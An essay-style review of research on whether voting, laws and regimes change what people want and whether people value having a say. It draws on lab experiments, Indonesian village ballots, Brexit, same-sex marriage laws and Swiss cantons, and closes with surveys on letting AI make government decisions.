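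Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei's new experiment shows how selection can look like an effect of democracy. They asked 216 students at the University of York to add up sets of five two-digit numbers for 20 minutes, with the internet available as a distraction. Some groups of three voted on whether to receive a flat £8 each or 25 pence per correct answer, and the computer chose for the other groups. Each student's pay depended only on her own work. Students in groups that chose payment by results got 47.8 sums right on average, against 41.0 where the computer had chosen it, a significant difference. But students who had voted for payment by results got many more sums right under it than those who had voted against it, and most members of the groups that chose it had voted for it. After reweighting to correct for this, the gap shrank to 3.5 sums, which could be chance. The estimate is too imprecise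 to rule out a modest effect.

They suggest that the results at York and Brown differed because people's earnings depended on one another only at Brown. A student deciding whether to cooperate has good reason to care what her partner will do, while a student adding numbers has no reason to care how hard the rest of her group is working.

Results are mixed well beyond these two experiments. Liu and van der Heijden (2019), in *Majority rule or dictatorship?*, for example, let groups choose their institutions repeatedly and found no evidence that people cooperate more when a majority vote decides than when a dictator does. Markussen and Tyran (2023), in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, list about two dozen papers that report a gain and sixteen that report mixed, null or negative results, and conclude that the gain should not be treated as an established regularity. This count does not account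 for the size or quality of the studies, and journals may be more willing to publish positive results.

Some of the differences have plausible explanations. Carlo Gallier (2020) found that voting in a mild punishment made its supporters more cooperative and its opponents less so by about the same amount, so there was no overall gain. Opponents at Brown did not react this way. Björn Vollan and colleagues (2017) repeated Tyran and Feld's Swiss experiment in China, where people contributed 59% under a fine they had chosen and 60% under the same fine when it was imposed. They attributed the difference from the Swiss result to authoritarian norms in China. But Markussen and Tyran cite experiments in Uganda and Egypt in which groups did better under leaders they had elected, so the effect is not confined to rich Western democracies.

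Group size may matter too. In an experiment Markussen ran with Thomas Jensen (2021), the gain was much larger in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. One person's vote is good evidence of the intentions of a group of four, but almost no evidence of a nation's. Dal Bó and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results apply to states or countries.

Groups can also vote down a useful rule, and they then often behave worse than groups that never had the choice. In the Chinese experiment, groups that rejected the fine contributed 38%, compared with 47% in groups that had no fine and no vote. So letting people choose can produce worse results on average than imposing a good rule, even when those who choose the rule follow it more faithfully.

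Most people live under laws that others voted for, often before they were born. *Inherited Institutions* reports an experiment in which one set of participants voted on an institution and played under it, and a second set then inherited the result. The first generation cooperated more when it had chosen the institution than when chance had imposed it. The second generation knew how the decision had been made but not how well people had cooperated, and it cooperated no more under an institution its predecessors had chosen than under one imposed by chance. It cooperated slightly less, however, when its predecessors had voted the institution down. These results count against the hope that a founding vote can give a law permanent authority, and they support Dewey's and Buchanan's emphasis on decisions that people can reopen.

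### A vote in Indonesian villages

In laboratory experiments, students play for a few dollars and never meet again. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, studied 49 villages on three Indonesian islands that were applying for money to build projects such as roads, irrigation channels and water supplies. Each village proposed one project on behalf of everybody and one on behalf of its women. Usually, small meetings in each hamlet suggest ideas, and representatives choose among them at a village meeting, which about 48 people attended on average. In 17 randomly chosen villages, the villagers chose among the hamlets' ideas by ballot instead, and turnout averaged 807 people, or 79% of those eligible.

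The ballot hardly affected what the villages asked for. The types of project proposed for the whole village did not change, although their locations shifted somewhat. The women's projects shifted towards poorer hamlets, but the types of project chosen were closer to what the village elite preferred. Olken thinks this may be because the elite had more say over which ideas poorer hamlets put forward. If so, the women who gained a vote were choosing from a list written largely by others.

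Opinions of the process and the project changed much more:

| What villagers said about the project or the programme | Increase in villages that voted |
|---|---|
| The project matched their wishes | 21 percentage points |
| They would benefit from it | 18 points |
| They would use it | 10 points |
| They were satisfied with the programme | 13 points |
| They would contribute labour, money or food | 17 points |

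Olken tested whether better projects could explain these gains. The gains shrank only a little when he controlled for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's own hamlet and whether it was their favourite. Men and women both voted on the general project and were more satisfied with it, while only women voted on the women's project and only they were more satisfied with it. A change in the projects seems unlikely to explain this pattern.

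Another possibility is that the losers received something in return. Olken found one village head who persuaded a hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to lobby for a road later, but no systematic evidence of such deals. Villagers who voted were also more likely than residents of the other villages to know which project their village had chosen, by 19 percentage points for the general project and 25 for the women's. Some of their extra satisfaction may come from knowing what was decided.

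Villagers told an interviewer that they would contribute labour, but Olken did not observe them doing so, and only about a quarter of the projects received funding. The gains were concentrated in poorer villages. The ballot raised the perceived fairness of the choice by 12 points in a village near the bottom of the sample's range of spending, and had no effect on it near the top. The villages without a ballot still held a meeting of representatives, so Olken compared two democratic procedures and did not test what happens when officials decide alone.

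### What the vote changed

A vote could alter behaviour by changing what people want, what they expect of one another, or what they feel bound to do. Only the first is strictly preference formation, and it is the hardest to find in these experiments.

Before the computer announced whether the vote counted, a student at Brown who voted for the fine presumably already wanted her group to cooperate. She was more likely to cooperate if the vote counted, but she may have wanted the same thing all along and simply trusted her partner more. That trust mattered because she needed to be 94% sure he would cooperate for it to be worth cooperating herself.

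One possible reason for more trust is that the result revealed how other people had voted. A student whose group had chosen the fine could work out that at least two of its four members supported it. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this in 2009 with 148 new students, who learned whether at least two or at most two members had voted for the fine. Among the fine's supporters, 63% cooperated when the computer imposed it and they knew that at least two members had wanted it, compared with 82% when the group's vote had decided. By this measure, information about votes accounts for about a fifth of the democracy effect, and the data are consistent with the information having no effect. In the working-paper version of the study, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2008) had argued that any measure of voting's effect should include what a vote reveals about other people, because revealing this is part of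 what voting does.

These sessions come close to testing government by prediction. Students knew that at least half of their group wanted the fine, and they got it, as they would from a government that acted on accurate forecasts of their votes. They still cooperated less than students whose votes had decided the outcome. But the computer imposed the fine at random, and people might respond differently if it had done so because their group wanted the fine.

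The test does not entirely rule out expectations as an explanation. Two students may have the same information about the votes, but the one whose group decided for itself may expect the others to take the decision more seriously. That expectation will be correct if the whole group shares it. The lack of an effect in York, where nobody's earnings depended on anyone else, also suggests that expectations matter.

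A study by Kenju Kamei, which Dal Bó describes, suggests that voting on a rule does more than change what people expect of others. Participants played a public goods game in two groups at once, with a different partner in each. Some had their votes on a rule counted in one group and ignored in the other. Among people who had voted for the rule in both groups, those whose vote had counted in one gave an average of 15.7 in the other, where the computer had imposed the rule. Those whose votes the computer had ignored in both groups gave 12.1. The vote in the first group told people nothing about their partner in the second, so having a say seems to have made them more willing to contribute, whether out of a sense of obligation or because they cared more about other people's earnings.

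If they did care more, economists would call that a change in "social preferences", but it would not be a change in which policy they wanted. People who had opposed the rule did not change significantly. Feeling bound by a decision is different from both, since someone can feel bound by a law she would still vote to repeal.

Olken's village experiment does little to settle this question. After the decision, he asked villagers to rank the proposed projects, but he warns that people may claim to have preferred whatever won. His survey could not distinguish a real change of mind from a wish to be on the winning side. His clearest finding is that people were happier with the same kind of project when they had voted for it. This supports the procedural reading, that people value having a say, more than the causal one.

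In some experiments people did change which rules they wanted, but through living under them. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let participants choose, before each of 30 rounds, between a group whose members could punish or reward one another and a group whose members could not. At first 37% chose the group with punishments. By the end 93% did, and they were putting almost all their money into the common pot. Most of them probably wanted to earn more throughout, and learned that punishments helped them do so. Even so, a system that recorded their preferences at the start would have shown a clear majority against the rule that nearly all of them later chose.

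## Observed changes in opinion after votes, laws and regime changes

Most participants in the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach came to want punishments after playing under them. Researchers cannot give an election or a law to half a country and withhold it from the other half. The nearest substitute is an accident of timing, such as whether someone reaches voting age a week before or a week after polling day.

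### The act of voting

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) gives a reason to expect that voting changes voters' opinions. It holds that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and that they may resolve the conflict by changing the beliefs. A woman who voted for a president who then does badly can't take back her vote, but she may come to judge him less harshly.

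*Sticking with Your Vote* (Washington and Mullainathan, 2009) compared Americans who had been just old enough to vote in a presidential election with those who had been just too young. Two years later, opinions of the president were two to three times as polarised among those who had been old enough. This is a better test of whether voting changes opinions than comparing voters with non-voters, because people who choose to vote tend to have stronger opinions already. But the eligible group was also slightly older, and campaigns target people who can vote, so voting may not explain the whole gap.

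In *Correcting Mistakes*, Elinder (2009) tested whether the effect lasts long enough to influence another vote. He used the same age limit but measured attitudes just before the next election, and found no effect in Sweden or the United States. Sweden is a good test because between 79% and 89% of its first-time voters turned out, compared with 48% of the young Americans in the earlier study. Elinder points out that at the next election, people who regret their vote can also correct it by voting for somebody else.

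*Downstream Effects of Voting on Turnout and Political Preferences* (Jessen, Kuehnle and Wagner, 2021) uses British surveys spanning seven general elections from 1992 to 2017. It compares people who turned 18 shortly before an election with people who turned 18 shortly after it and had to wait years for their first chance to vote. The table shows the difference between the two groups in percentage points. The first row covers the elections themselves, and the other rows cover the years that followed each one.

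| Outcome | First election | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted | +53.3 | −3.2 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Supports or feels close to a party | +3.7 | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Names a party she would vote for | +5.2 | +3.4 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

Being able to vote made young people somewhat more partisan, but only for a few years. It did not raise their later turnout. The small fall in turnout at the second election disappears when Jessen and colleagues slightly change the statistical method.

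From the second election on, however, both groups could vote, so the later columns compare people who started early with people who started a few years later. Even if a first vote changed everyone permanently, the groups would look alike once the younger one had caught up. The design cannot show what happens to people who never vote, such as citizens whose AI delegates do all their voting.

In *Does the age of first vote affect future voting and political attitudes?*, on the Journal of Politics blog, Jessen and colleagues suggest that American studies have more often found that voting becomes a habit because registration is harder in the United States. First-time voters there have to get past an obstacle that is gone the next time.

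American evidence on attitudes now points the same way as the British evidence. *Is Voting Transformative?* (Holbein, Rangel and colleagues, 2023) combined a large survey of young Americans with a meta-analysis of all the studies that could identify a causal effect. People induced to vote did not differ afterwards in their broader attitudes and behaviour from similar people who had not been induced to vote.

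Dewey thought that voting matters mostly for the discussion it forces beforehand. These results are little evidence against his view, because both groups of young people lived through the same campaigns, and comparing them misses any effect the campaigns had on everyone.

### The Brexit referendum

Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union shows that a campaign can create new political identities. At the general election a year earlier, fewer than 10% of people had named the EU among the two most important issues facing the country. *Divided by the Vote* (Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley, 2020) found that by September 2017, 75% thought of themselves as a "Leaver" or a "Remainer", slightly more than the 74% who identified with a political party.

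The new Leave and Remain identities affected attitudes that had little to do with Europe. Only 45% of Leavers and 30% of Remainers said they would be happy for their child to marry someone from the other side. After controlling for party loyalty, Hobolt and colleagues also found that Leavers rated the past year's economy almost three quarters of a point higher than Remainers on a five-point scale. The gap between Conservative and Labour supporters was smaller.

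The vote itself probably did not create these identities. About as many people held them in early 2016, when the campaign was starting, as in 2019, and the later small increase in Remainers came almost entirely from people who had not voted in the referendum. The names people used for themselves and their opponents came from the Electoral Commission, which in 2015 replaced the planned answers "Yes" and "No" with "Remain" and "Leave" to make the question clearer.

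We can't observe Britain without the referendum, so it is hard to rule out the main rival explanation, that the campaign revealed an existing division. Leavers tended to be older and to have fewer qualifications, and those differences predate 2016. Hobolt and colleagues accept that the referendum mobilised older social divisions, but argue that the labels let people treat these divisions as teams. Their evidence shows that people came to care more about the question and to think worse of the other side, but not that the campaign changed how many people wanted to leave.

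Leave and Remain identities have outlasted the issue of Brexit. In LSE's *How Brexit remade Britain's political identities* (2026), Hobolt says two thirds of people still feel like Leavers or Remainers. She thinks the referendum gave people a side on a prominent, divisive issue, and that taking a side made it harder to admit a mistake. Both big parties were also divided, so the new loyalties didn't merge with party loyalties. She traces the referendum to a quarrel within the Conservative Party, at a time when about 2% of the public thought the EU was the top issue.

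### Attitudes before and after marriage laws

Governments often pass similar laws at different times, which lets researchers compare places that have changed the law with places that have not. By June 2015, 35 American states had legalised same-sex marriage, and the Supreme Court then imposed it on the other 15. *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues, 2019) used data from about a million people who had taken tests of bias on a public website. According to McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019), antigay bias fell about twice as fast after a state legalised same-sex marriage as it had before. Bias rose in the 15 states where the Court imposed it.

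This resembles the democracy effect at Brown, where students cooperated more under a fine they had chosen. It has the same weakness, because the states that legalised first may have been those where opinion was already shifting fastest, and the 15 that held out were probably those where most people objected. The researchers accept that attitudes and laws may have reinforced each other.

*Do Laws Shape Attitudes?* (Aksoy, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) uses surveys of more than 325,000 people in 32 European countries from 2002 to 2016. It compares changes in attitudes in countries that introduced same-sex marriage or registered partnerships with changes in countries that did not, allowing for each country's existing trend. A new law was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the share of people who agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, about a third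 of the ten-point rise over the period. Attitudes towards other minorities, such as immigrants, did not change with the laws, so a general shift towards liberal views is unlikely to explain the result.

When Aksoy and colleagues simply compared countries that had such laws with countries that did not, the difference in attitudes was three to ten times larger. Most of that difference seems to arise because countries that are already tolerant are more likely to pass these laws. Even the remaining 3.5 points could be too high if attitudes had started changing faster just before parliaments acted, because that change would look like an effect of the law.

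Researchers also disagree about whose opinions change. Aksoy and colleagues found the largest gains among religious, rural and less educated people in countries with less gender equality. *Effects of Same-Sex Legislation on Attitudes toward Homosexuality* reports that partnership laws affected only people who were already generally supportive. Abou-Chadi and Finnigan (2019), in *Rights for Same-Sex Couples and Public Attitudes Toward Gays and Lesbians*, argue that the kind of law matters, because registered partnerships mark out a separate group that receives new benefits.

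India provides a cleaner test, because a law there required randomly chosen village councils to have a woman as leader. The economist Lori Beaman and her colleagues found that men who had lived under a female leader rated women as more effective leaders than other men did. But living under a female leader did not change men's stated preference for male leaders.

### What people want and what they will say

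Surveys record what people say they want, which people sometimes misstate because of social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Suppose 60 out of 100 villagers privately accept gay couples, but only 20 say so because the other 40 expect their neighbours to disapprove. A new law leads those 40 to think they are not alone, and they speak up. A pollster would report a rise in support from 20% to 60%, although nobody's private view had changed.

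People could also give false answers in the other direction. If the law made the 40 villagers who object afraid to say so, the pollster would find unanimous support. Guerra Ochoa raises this problem about a survey in Iowa, where a court legalised same-sex marriage in 2009. Some people gave more favourable answers after the ruling, especially those whose age, education and other characteristics predicted support. But they may only have been adjusting their answers to what now seemed acceptable.

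*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) followed 1,063 people from March 2015 until four weeks after the Supreme Court's ruling, and asked them separately about their own opinions and what they thought other Americans believed. Participants came to think that other Americans were more supportive of gay marriage, but their own opinions did not change, as the researchers explain in *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* (Behavioral Scientist). But four weeks is a short time, and people may take longer to change their minds than to notice that the rules have changed.

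Other researchers have looked for measures that give people less reason to misrepresent their views. Guerra Ochoa (2022), in *Are all same-sex marriage rights created equal?*, counted Google searches for a homophobic slur. By this measure, homophobia was 25% lower after state legislatures legalised same-sex marriage and 35% higher after courts did. He attributes the difference to anger at unelected judges for settling a contested question. But courts may have acted first in states where legislators saw too little support to act, and some people search for a slur because they have seen it in the news.

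His study and that of Ofosu and colleagues, who tested unconscious associations as well as asking direct questions, both found that hidden attitudes changed and sometimes became more hostile. If these findings are right, the laws changed more than what people would say, and who made the law may have affected which way opinion moved.

Kuran thought that when people misstate their preferences in public, their society's true preferences could eventually change. People who hide an opinion also stop giving the reasons for it, so the next generation hears fewer of those reasons and may sincerely accept the official view. A law that silences its opponents can therefore gain sincere supporters, whether the law is good or bad.

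### Voters who follow their party

The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that people often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's policy opinions. His book *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used surveys that had interviewed the same people several times, so he could see whether their policy opinions or their choice of candidate changed first. Knight and Dewey hoped for the opposite order, in which people form opinions through argument and then choose politicians who share them.

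One of his cases is the 2000 American presidential election, when George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. People who learned during the campaign where the candidates stood tended to adopt the position of the one they already preferred. Few switched candidates to match their own view of the policy. If the campaign arguments had persuaded people directly, one would expect supporters of both candidates to have moved in the same direction.

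In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard studied Danish voters who were surveyed both before and after parties on the centre-right suddenly reversed their positions on unemployment benefits and early retirement, two prominent parts of the welfare state, in 2010 and 2011. Supporters' opinions moved quickly and substantially towards their party's new position, even among people who had previously held the opposite view.

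Preference falsification is a possible explanation here too, since a loyal supporter might repeat the party line to an interviewer without believing it. Or supporters may have reasonably trusted a party that shared their values to know more about pensions than they did. In that case, they changed their beliefs about which policy would work but kept their basic aims, as Przeworski would expect.

Both studies support the causal reading, because party competition is a democratic process and it changed which policies people said they wanted. But they weaken the claim that citizens form the public will together. A party that justifies its policy with a poll of its own supporters may be citing an opinion it produced, which is close to what Schumpeter meant by a manufactured will. The influence also does not depend on the quality of the discussion. Anyone voters trust could use it, including, perhaps,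 a persuasive AI system.

### Living under a regime

The division of Germany let researchers compare people who had shared a country until 1945 and then spent over forty years under opposite systems. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), by the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state should be responsible for the financial security of groups such as the old, the sick and the unemployed. East Germans favoured state provision more than West Germans did, even after the economists adjusted for differences such as income. The gap was larger among older people, and older East Germans had lived longer under communism.

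The gap was also narrowing, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would close in one or two generations. They attributed about two thirds of the narrowing to people changing their minds and the rest to older people dying and younger ones growing up.

Fear of the regime cannot explain these answers, because East Germany no longer existed when people gave them. Fear had affected what people said under the regime. In a survey Kuran quotes, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. He argues that people had hidden their discontent from one another and so could not see how common it was. East Germans seem to have privately rejected the regime while sincerely adopting some of its ideas about what a state should provide.

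In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (2020), Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann dispute the comparison between East and West Germany. They show that the two regions already differed before the war, when the East had more working-class people and more support for the communists. About a fifth of East Germans also left for the West before the Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control were presumably more likely to go. Neither point easily explains why opinions converged after 1990, so the regime probably accounts for part of the gap, but not all.

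Democracy may create support for itself in the same way. *On the Endogeneity of Political Preferences* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln, 2015) used 380,000 survey answers from 104 countries to compare people in the same country and year who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. Those who had lived under it longer supported it more. About 8.5 extra years made as much difference as having a secondary rather than only a primary education. Age could also explain this pattern, since it helps determine how long someone has lived under a system, so the paper had to separate the two statistically. People who grew up in a democracy may also say they support it because they have learned that praising it is polite.

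*(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (2025), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, confirmed the pattern in more than 110 countries. Nearly all of the increase in support came from people who had lived under democracies that performed well, with economic growth, peace, little corruption and decent public services. This partly answers the worry that a process can create its own approval, because a system that merely taught people to like it would gain support even when it governed badly.

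Christopher Claassen reached a different result in *In the Mood for Democracy?* (2020). He followed public opinion in 135 countries over up to 30 years and found that support for democracy tended to fall when a country became more democratic and rise when it became less so, a pattern he compares to a thermostat. Both findings could be right, since he tracked whole countries over time while the others mainly compared people within a country. If so, people may slowly come to value democracy by living under it, but still be disappointed whenever it expands.

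### What is specific to democratic institutions

A communist state, a court and a party leadership have all changed what people wanted, or at least what they said they wanted. Democracy differs in what people can do about such influence, so evidence that it shapes preferences is not by itself an argument for voting.

In a democracy, several organisations compete to shape opinion, and people can leave one for another. The Danish voters who adopted their party's new line on pensions could hear other parties attack it, and the government lost the next election, in September 2011, for this and many other reasons. East Germans who doubted their government's view of the state had no legal opposition party to join. Competition keeps the rejected alternative available, which Elster considered necessary for finding out whether people are merely resigned. It does not make every opinion well founded,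 since Brexit's two camps heard each other's case for years and mostly grew more hostile.

A secret ballot also lets people express preferences they would hide from a neighbour or a pollster. In October 1988, Chile's military government asked voters whether General Augusto Pinochet should remain in power for eight more years. Most polls that year had shown "Yes" well ahead, but "No" won with about 55% of the vote. Some Chileans had probably been afraid to tell pollsters the truth. Others may have changed their minds in the final month, when the opposition had fifteen minutes of television every night to make its case. Either way, a government that acted on the polls would have kept Pinochet in office.

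## Surveys on whether people care how decisions are made

In 1988 Chileans used their vote to get rid of a ruler. On the procedural view, people value having a vote even when it makes no difference to the result. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in happiness surveys and in experiments in which people judge decisions made in different ways.

### Happiness in Swiss cantons

Economists usually assume that people care about what they get. Frey and Stutzer (2004) argue in *Beyond Outcomes* that people also gain or lose well-being from how a decision is made, whatever the decision is. They call this procedural utility. For instance, someone may prefer to decide for herself even if she expects an adviser to choose better on average.

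Switzerland's 26 cantons, or states, differ in how easily citizens can intervene in politics between elections. In some cantons, citizens need few signatures to force a vote on a law, or can challenge fairly small items of public spending. Frey and Stutzer scored citizens' rights in each canton from 1 to 6. They compared the scores with interviews from 1992 to 1994, in which more than 6,000 residents rated their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale.

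People in cantons with strong rights were 0.22 points more satisfied, but this might be because they had better policies, since referendums push politicians closer to what voters want. To test this, Frey and Stutzer looked at foreigners, who made up 18.5% of the population and lived under the same policies as their Swiss neighbours but could not vote. If strong rights helped only by producing better policies, both groups should have gained about equally. Instead, Swiss citizens were 0.55 points more satisfied than foreigners in cantons with weak rights and 0.80 points more satisfied in cantons with strong rights. After adjusting for income, health and other characteristics, Frey and Stutzer attributed about two thirds of the benefit of stronger rights to procedural utility.

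The benefit seemed to come from having the rights, whether or not people used them. Neither high turnout nor frequent ballots was associated with greater satisfaction. If that is right, even a citizen who rarely votes would lose something under a government that stopped holding votes because it could predict the results.

Later studies cast doubt on the link between direct-democratic rights and happiness. The cantons with the strongest rights are mostly German-speaking, and German-speaking Swiss are more satisfied with their lives, perhaps for reasons unrelated to referendums. Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used newer data and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they controlled for language. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*,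 found a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be perfect) between a canton's rights and its linguistic culture. None of their 12 models that adjusted for differences in linguistic culture showed a substantial positive effect of these rights on life satisfaction.

Frey and Stutzer also adjusted for language and still found their effect. Because there are only 26 cantons and rights are so closely tied to language, modest differences in data or method can change the result. Language could also distort their comparison of citizens with foreigners, but only if it affects the two groups differently. For example, immigrants might find it easier to settle in French-speaking cantons. An adjustment that treats everyone in a canton alike would not correct for that.

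Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter also found that foreigners were more satisfied than citizens with how Swiss democracy works, by almost half a point out of ten, although they were less satisfied with their lives. This fits poorly with the idea that foreigners are less happy because they cannot vote. They suggest that foreigners view the system more favourably because they see it from outside. People tended to be more satisfied with democracy in cantons that held more ballots. The difference between one ballot measure a year and twelve was 0.4 to 0.5 points, though it was not statistically clear in every model. Voting on issues may therefore improve people's opinion of their political system without making them noticeably happier.

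### Fair procedures and favourable results

Governments often hope that people who lose a vote will accept the result if the procedure was fair. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, tested this in 28 experiments in Sweden. Most of them followed the same steps:

1. Participants read about a proposal, such as banning religious symbols in local schools, and say whether they support it.
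2. They read that citizens decided the matter in a referendum, or that politicians or expert officials did. The researchers choose the version at random.
3. They learn whether the ban passed.
4. They rate how fair the process was and how willing they are to accept the decision.

Nine of the experiments used real money. School classes received about $290 on average and had to use a procedure the researchers had picked to decide whether to give it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a celebration.

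The next table shows how much the procedure and the result each changed people's willingness to accept the decision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Decision and participants | Procedures compared | Effect of the procedure | Effect of getting one's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious symbols, 312 travellers at a station | Referendum or expert officials | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Religious symbols, 299 travellers | Referendum or politicians | 0.011 | 0.329 |
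| Class money, 210 pupils | Ordinary vote, or one the organisers made the class repeat | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| Local ban on begging, 1,001 randomly selected adults | Referendum or local council | 0.024 | 0.416 |

In all four studies, getting their way mattered more to people than how the decision was made. Even when the organisers made pupils vote again to help the losing side, the result had almost twice as much effect as this interference. This does not show that the participants were selfish, because people can want a result for unselfish reasons. Esaiasson and colleagues give the example of someone who opposes a congestion charge because it hits poor drivers hardest.

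Getting the decision they wanted also made people rate the process as fairer in 25 of the 27 main experiments. In the begging experiment, it raised the fairness rating by 0.258, while holding a referendum raised it by 0.123. So when a survey finds that citizens consider a process fair, this may be partly because many of them got the decision they wanted.

The results in *Process vs. Outcome?* (Werner and Marien 2020) look more favourable to procedures. In twelve experiments in the Netherlands and Sweden, with 5,352 participants, people rated participatory processes as fairer than decisions by representatives, even when they disliked the outcome. Werner and Marien argue that researchers should compare participation with the way governments decide now, not with an ideal in which losers are as content as winners. Their findings are compatible with the Swedish ones, since people in the begging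 experiment thought a referendum was fairer than a council decision but were hardly more willing to accept its result.

People may care about the voting rule as well as who votes. In 2023 the Swiss city of Aarau let residents decide how to spend 50,000 francs on projects they had proposed. Each of the 1,703 voters divided ten points among at least three projects. The city used a counting rule called equal shares, which gives every voter control of an equal part of the budget, so that several cheap projects can beat one popular but expensive one. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that voters preferred such methods to majority voting and found them fairer, even when their own projects lost. But only about 12% of eligible residents voted, and they probably cared more than most about how the city decided.

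The Swedish results suggest that people care mostly about getting what they want. This doesn't favour a perfect predictor over a vote, because both would produce the same winners and losers and only the procedure would differ. The procedure usually had a small effect in Sweden, but every procedure tested there left the decision to human beings. People might mind much more if no human made it. Esaiasson and colleagues also measured only whether people would accept a single decision. They point out that fair procedures may still build trust in government over many years, which an experiment lasting one lesson cannot show.

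### Opinions about AI in government

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveys people around the world about AI. In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues (2026), it asked 1,103 participants in 69 countries more directly about handing over decisions.

| View | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| Would most like an AI to help them understand community issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| Would most like a human to decide community matters for them | 8.4% |
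| Would most like an AI to decide community matters for them | 3.7% |
| AI should never set the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than people | 65.8% |
| AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decides more accurately than people | 70.6% |
| AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% |
| Would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than hold a longer meeting in person | 33.0% |

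More than a third thought AI could decide better than their representatives, but fewer than one in 25 wanted it to decide for them. Unless the two questions went to very different people, most of those who rated AI above their representatives still did not want it to decide for them. The procedural reading predicts this. However, people may say that AI "could" do better mainly to express contempt for politicians.

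Few people wanted a human to decide for them either, so they were rejecting delegation in general, not only to AI. Yet representative government works by delegation, and most people in democracies tolerate it. Deciding for oneself may appeal more in a survey than when it takes up an evening. When the question mentioned a long meeting, a third of respondents preferred to let an AI apply the rules.

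The sample cannot show what any country's voters want. CIP recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Two thirds of them were under 35, most were urban and used to the internet, and each country had about 16 participants on average. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes respondents in earlier rounds as a representative sample of the globe, but CIP says the ninth round is not a nationally representative poll. Contrasts between answers from the same sample are more informative than the exact percentages.

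Experiments can show how easily such opinions change. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) gave 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. In some, officials did the work, and in others an AI system did it faster and better. The AI versions raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but they also strengthened people's feeling that the country was losing control over important decisions.

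Other participants read the same praise of AI plus a paragraph warning that the state might become unable to manage without AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody might understand how it reached them. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI. The share who felt a loss of control was 45.4% when officials did the work and 81.6% when people read that the state might come to depend on AI.

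The comparison was biased against AI, because nobody read a paragraph about the faults of human officials. Reading a few sentences about an imaginary tax office also changed how much people trusted their whole government, which suggests they did not hold these opinions very firmly.

AI may also put people off taking part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 experiment in which 1,850 Germans saw descriptions of tasks in organised political discussions, such as summarising comments or checking facts. Each description gave the task to a person or an AI, chosen at random. People were less willing to join when an AI did the task, by 0.30 points against an average of 3.95, and they expected a worse discussion. The drop in willingness was about 0.15 standard deviations, which is small compared with the differences between people.

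Respondents did not mind AI checking facts, but they were especially wary of it summarising or organising arguments, the tasks many specialists think it does best. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI showed little or none of this reluctance. An assembly run by AI might therefore attract too many people who like AI, and could then overstate public support for AI if AI were the topic.

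Using a system may leave a better impression than reading about one. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 people. An AI interviewer collected personal experiences of policy issues, and a display showed them beside predictions of each policy's support. People who explored the display thought the decisions more legitimate, even though every decision went against what they had said they wanted. Because the display included other people's experiences, the result does not show that people would accept a prediction alone. If hearing such experiences helps people accept fair decisions that go against them, it may also help them accept unfair ones.

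Survey answers may also be a poor guide to how people would vote. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which more than 60% of respondents approved of a system that gave AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, support for an "AI mayor" fell from one election to the next, and the candidate won only 516 votes in 2022. But voters often ignore fringe candidates, whether or not AI is involved.

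### Answers that experience may change

Almost nobody in these surveys had lived under a government that let AI make its decisions, so they were guessing how they would feel about it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that direct experience might make people more favourable, but they also think opinion could worsen if AI takes people's jobs, or that people could stop noticing it. CIP also expects attitudes to change, and warns that letting AI decide could become the default. In its survey, 26.6% were already comfortable with an AI representing their arguments, and 9.5% with one attending a meeting in their place.

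Opinion about AI could shift as much as opinion about punishments did in the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, and it could shift in either direction. People might come to like a system that settles a parking dispute in a minute, or lose patience with it the first time they try to appeal.

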